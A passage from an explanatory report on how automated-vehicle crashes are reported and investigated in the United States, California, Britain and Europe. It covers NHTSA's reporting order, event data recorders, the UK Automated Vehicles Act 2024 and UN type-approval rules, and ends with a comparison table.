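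Several reports may describe one crash, so NHTSA gives them a shared identifier where it can match them. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS or the reverse, and the agency has been correcting these errors. NHTSA also withholds the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number, which protects the people involved but makes it harder to match a report to a news story or police record.

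The file therefore does little to directly help Level 2 drivers and robotaxi passengers decide how much to trust the vehicle. It may still help them indirectly if researchers or reporters find a pattern in it and NHTSA then investigates.

### Reporting a crash and explaining it

Crash reports are meant to help NHTSA decide what to look into, and they cannot be expected to explain what only a full investigation can establish. The agency told OMB that a report takes about two hours to prepare, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time and an hour of an engineer's. NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash took 20 months.

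NHTSA rejected a proposal to have the reports independently verified because it wants them while the evidence is fresh. A company must therefore report an alleged crash even if it does not yet know whether the allegation is true. This is sensible for an early warning, but the narrative may contain the company's first guess. For example, Waymo's first explanation of how its cars behaved around school buses was incomplete, and the company later changed it.

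If a manufacturer later decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, federal law requires it to notify NHTSA and describe the defect, as Waymo did in its recall filing. NHTSA can also open an investigation and demand more data, and NTSB can conduct its own. But many crashes lead to neither a defect notice nor an investigation, so the public may never learn why they happened.

Some failures don't involve an impact. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter that NHTSA sent to developers in July 2026 about driverless vehicles that had entered emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. The agency called this "a clear pattern". Two months earlier, NHTSA had declined to make companies report near misses because of the extra work involved. It can still learn of such events from complaints and the news, but it then depends on witnesses, who are more likely to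 notice a robotaxi blocking a fire engine than one that stops just short of a cyclist.

Later in July, NHTSA opened a public docket on updating its guidance for automated vehicles, including remote assistance and what should happen after a crash. The Transportation Department also asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, according to Mondaq. Depending on how Congress and NHTSA write them, these measures could require companies to learn from failures as well as report them.

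### What vehicle data recorders keep

Most new cars have an *event data recorder*, which saves measurements such as speed, braking and steering when it detects a crash. The European Union has required one in all new cars since July 2024. American law does not require them in ordinary cars, but NHTSA sets standards for those that manufacturers install. In December 2024, the agency decided to lengthen the pre-crash recording from five seconds to 20.

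The extra recording time would help capture handovers. In the hypothetical barrier crash, a five-second record would begin three seconds after the Level 2 system switched off, so it would miss the handover, the most important event. A 20-second record could show the driver's steering and braking before and after the handover.

These recorders were designed around collisions between vehicles, and they can miss a collision with a pedestrian. They usually trigger when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a two-tonne car hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), the impact alone slows the car by only about 2 km/h. The recorder may save nothing unless an airbag or another safety device also triggers it.

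An ordinary recorder also can't show whether the driver or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, therefore requires a second type of recorder. It records when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records can settle a dispute between the driver and the manufacturer over whether the driver or the car was to blame.

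Neither kind of recorder would have explained the Tempe crash, because only Uber's own logs showed how its software had failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path. A rule on recorders is therefore most useful when investigators also have the power to obtain such logs and the skill to read them.

### California, Britain and Europe

California has its own reporting rules. Through 2025, they required companies testing automated vehicles to notify the state's DMV within ten days of any collision that caused injury, death or any amount of property damage. The DMV publishes these reports, including a description of each collision, so outsiders can sometimes find details there that a company withheld from the federal file. Companies also had to report each year how far their test cars had driven and how often the automation had disengaged.

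Disengagements are a poor measure of safety, because a cautious test driver takes over more often than a careless one. In 2025, the DMV proposed to collect reports of problems such as system failures and vehicles that stopped and could not move instead. A separate state law, which applies from July 2026, lets police give the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. This gives the state a record of violations that harm nobody, which the federal order does not provide. The law does not require the company to explain why the car broke the rule.

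Britain has gone furthest towards separating the two duties. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles and reduce the risk of harm. The Act applies the no-blame principle to their work. Inspectors can demand information from companies, and the best evidence is usually in the developer's logs. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information, or give false safety information, in certain dealings with the authorities, so an omission like Cruise's could lead to prosecution in Britain.

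These inspectors resemble the robot investigation branches that Winfield and colleagues wanted, but they cover only road vehicles. Their value will depend on how the government uses its powers. An inspectorate with too few software specialists would have to rely on the company's account of its own code. The government's timetable from 2025 schedules full implementation of the Act for the second half of 2027, so most of the system is not yet operating in 2026.

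In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval for a type of vehicle before selling it, and reporting is a condition of keeping that approval. UN Regulation 171 sets this condition for Level 2 systems. The wording the Alliance quotes has the same weakness as the American order, because it covers only occurrences that the manufacturer "becomes aware of". An EU regulation from 2022 also requires makers of fully automated vehicles to report on how the vehicles perform in service.

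| | Duty to report | Who explains the cause | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Named companies, within five days or monthly | The manufacturer if it finds a defect; NHTSA or NTSB if they investigate | Order in force to April 2028; renewal of the paperwork approval requested; permanent regulation planned |
| California | Companies testing vehicles, within ten days under the 2025 rules | No automatic duty, but the DMV can suspend a permit | Police notices apply from July |
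| Britain | Depends on regulations under the 2024 Act | Independent inspectors, in the incidents they investigate | Act passed; full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| UN and EU rules | The manufacturer tells the approval authority about safety-critical occurrences | The manufacturer and the authority, through follow-up | Event data recorders compulsory in all new EU cars; reporting rules for Level 2 and fully automated vehicles adopted |

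American federal policy could narrow these differences by removing some state rules. NHTSA wants a single national framework to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws, and the Alliance wants a ban on separate state and local reporting. A single form would be simpler for companies operating in several states, but if Congress ended California's reports while companies could still withhold their narratives from the federal file, outsiders would know less about crashes than they do now. A national system should at least preserve the details that the best state system publishes.
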